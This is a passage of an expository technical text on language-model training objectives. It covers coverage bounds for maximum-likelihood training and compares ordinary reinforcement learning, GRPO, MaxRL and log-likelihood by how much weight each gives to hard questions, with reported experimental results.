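An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. With that excess, the bound allows the model to miss 85% of responses at N = 1,000. Guaranteeing that it misses at most 10% requires an N of about 10²². Longer responses weaken the guarantee further. Chen and colleagues show that, even for a class of models with a single parameter, the excess loss after training on n responses of H tokens can be at least H/(4n).

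Their main theorem gives a bound that doesn't depend on response length. If a model gives a training response less than 1/N of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that response is at least ln N lower than the true distribution's. A model that does this often can't have the highest likelihood on the training set unless it makes up the difference on other responses, and there are few ways to do that in a limited class. For a finite class of |Π| models that includes the true distribution, the coverage of the model with the lowest training loss is at most of order (ln |Π| + ln(1/δ))/n with probability 1 − δ.

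In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the excess loss at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the response, while coverage did not grow with length. The excess loss kept falling even when coverage got worse, and for large N, coverage predicted success within N attempts better than excess loss did. Outside such artificial tasks, nobody can measure coverage directly, because it depends on the true probability of each response. Chen and colleagues therefore propose choosing checkpoints by comparing candidate models with one another.

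### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains on the right-or-wrong mark itself. The model samples answers to a training question and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The simplest version maximises the average of p over questions, which is the expected accuracy of a single sampled answer, or one minus the soft error. The training objective and the test score are then the same measure, so a difference between training and test accuracy is an ordinary generalisation gap.

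The mark has no useful derivative, but the method doesn't need one. Let m(z) be the probability of a complete response z. Then p is the sum of m(z) over all correct responses. Because the gradient of m(z) is m(z) times the gradient of ln m(z),

gradient of p = average of (reward × gradient of ln m(z))

where the average is over responses drawn from the model. Training makes each correct response it has drawn more likely.

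*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates this objective to log-likelihood. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so likelihood puts far more weight on questions that the model rarely gets right. The usual series for the logarithm gives

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Maximising ln p therefore means maximising the chance of success within one attempt, plus half the chance of success within two, a third of the chance within three, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only the first term.

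The paper's method, MaxRL, keeps the first T terms by changing one line of the algorithm. It draws T responses, sums the gradient of ln m(z) over the correct ones, and divides by the number of correct responses instead of by T. When at least one response is correct, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^T, this average has expected value (gradient of p)/p. The expected update is therefore the gradient of p times (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p. More samples bring the objective closer to log-likelihood, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce noise. *RL2ML* (2026) builds a wider family of objectives on the same exact match.

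GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, lies between the two for hard questions. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that it approximately maximises the arcsine of √p. The table gives the weight each method puts on the gradient of p.

| Chance of a correct answer, p | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO | MaxRL, T = 16 | Log-likelihood |
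|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Training on an objective that exactly matched the test score did not give the best test results. On ImageNet, where exact likelihood training is possible, a ResNet-50 trained by ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved on its low starting accuracy. This is consistent with the weak gradient of soft error on confident mistakes. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed cross-entropy training. In a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with four samples per maze did better than RLOO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, with 128.

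On GSM8K, a small language model trained for up to 50 passes over the same questions. With RLOO and GRPO, its first-attempt accuracy peaked after about 10 passes, while its chance of solving a question within many attempts fell sharply. With MaxRL, first-attempt accuracy rose more slowly at first but overtook the other two methods after about 30 passes, and the chance of success within many attempts fell much less. On Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. Given a perfect checker, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate.

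MaxRL improves success within many attempts by moving from ordinary reinforcement learning towards log-likelihood, while Chen, Raventós and colleagues improved it by moving from log-loss to a loss for N attempts. These results are compatible because both changes shift training towards questions the model seldom gets right. Relative to easy questions, hard ones count least in ordinary reinforcement learning, more under log-likelihood and most under the loss for N attempts. The two likelihoods also differ, because fine-tuning repeatedly raises the probability of one reference solution, while MaxRL raises the total probability of all correct answers and can leave it spread over many different solutions.
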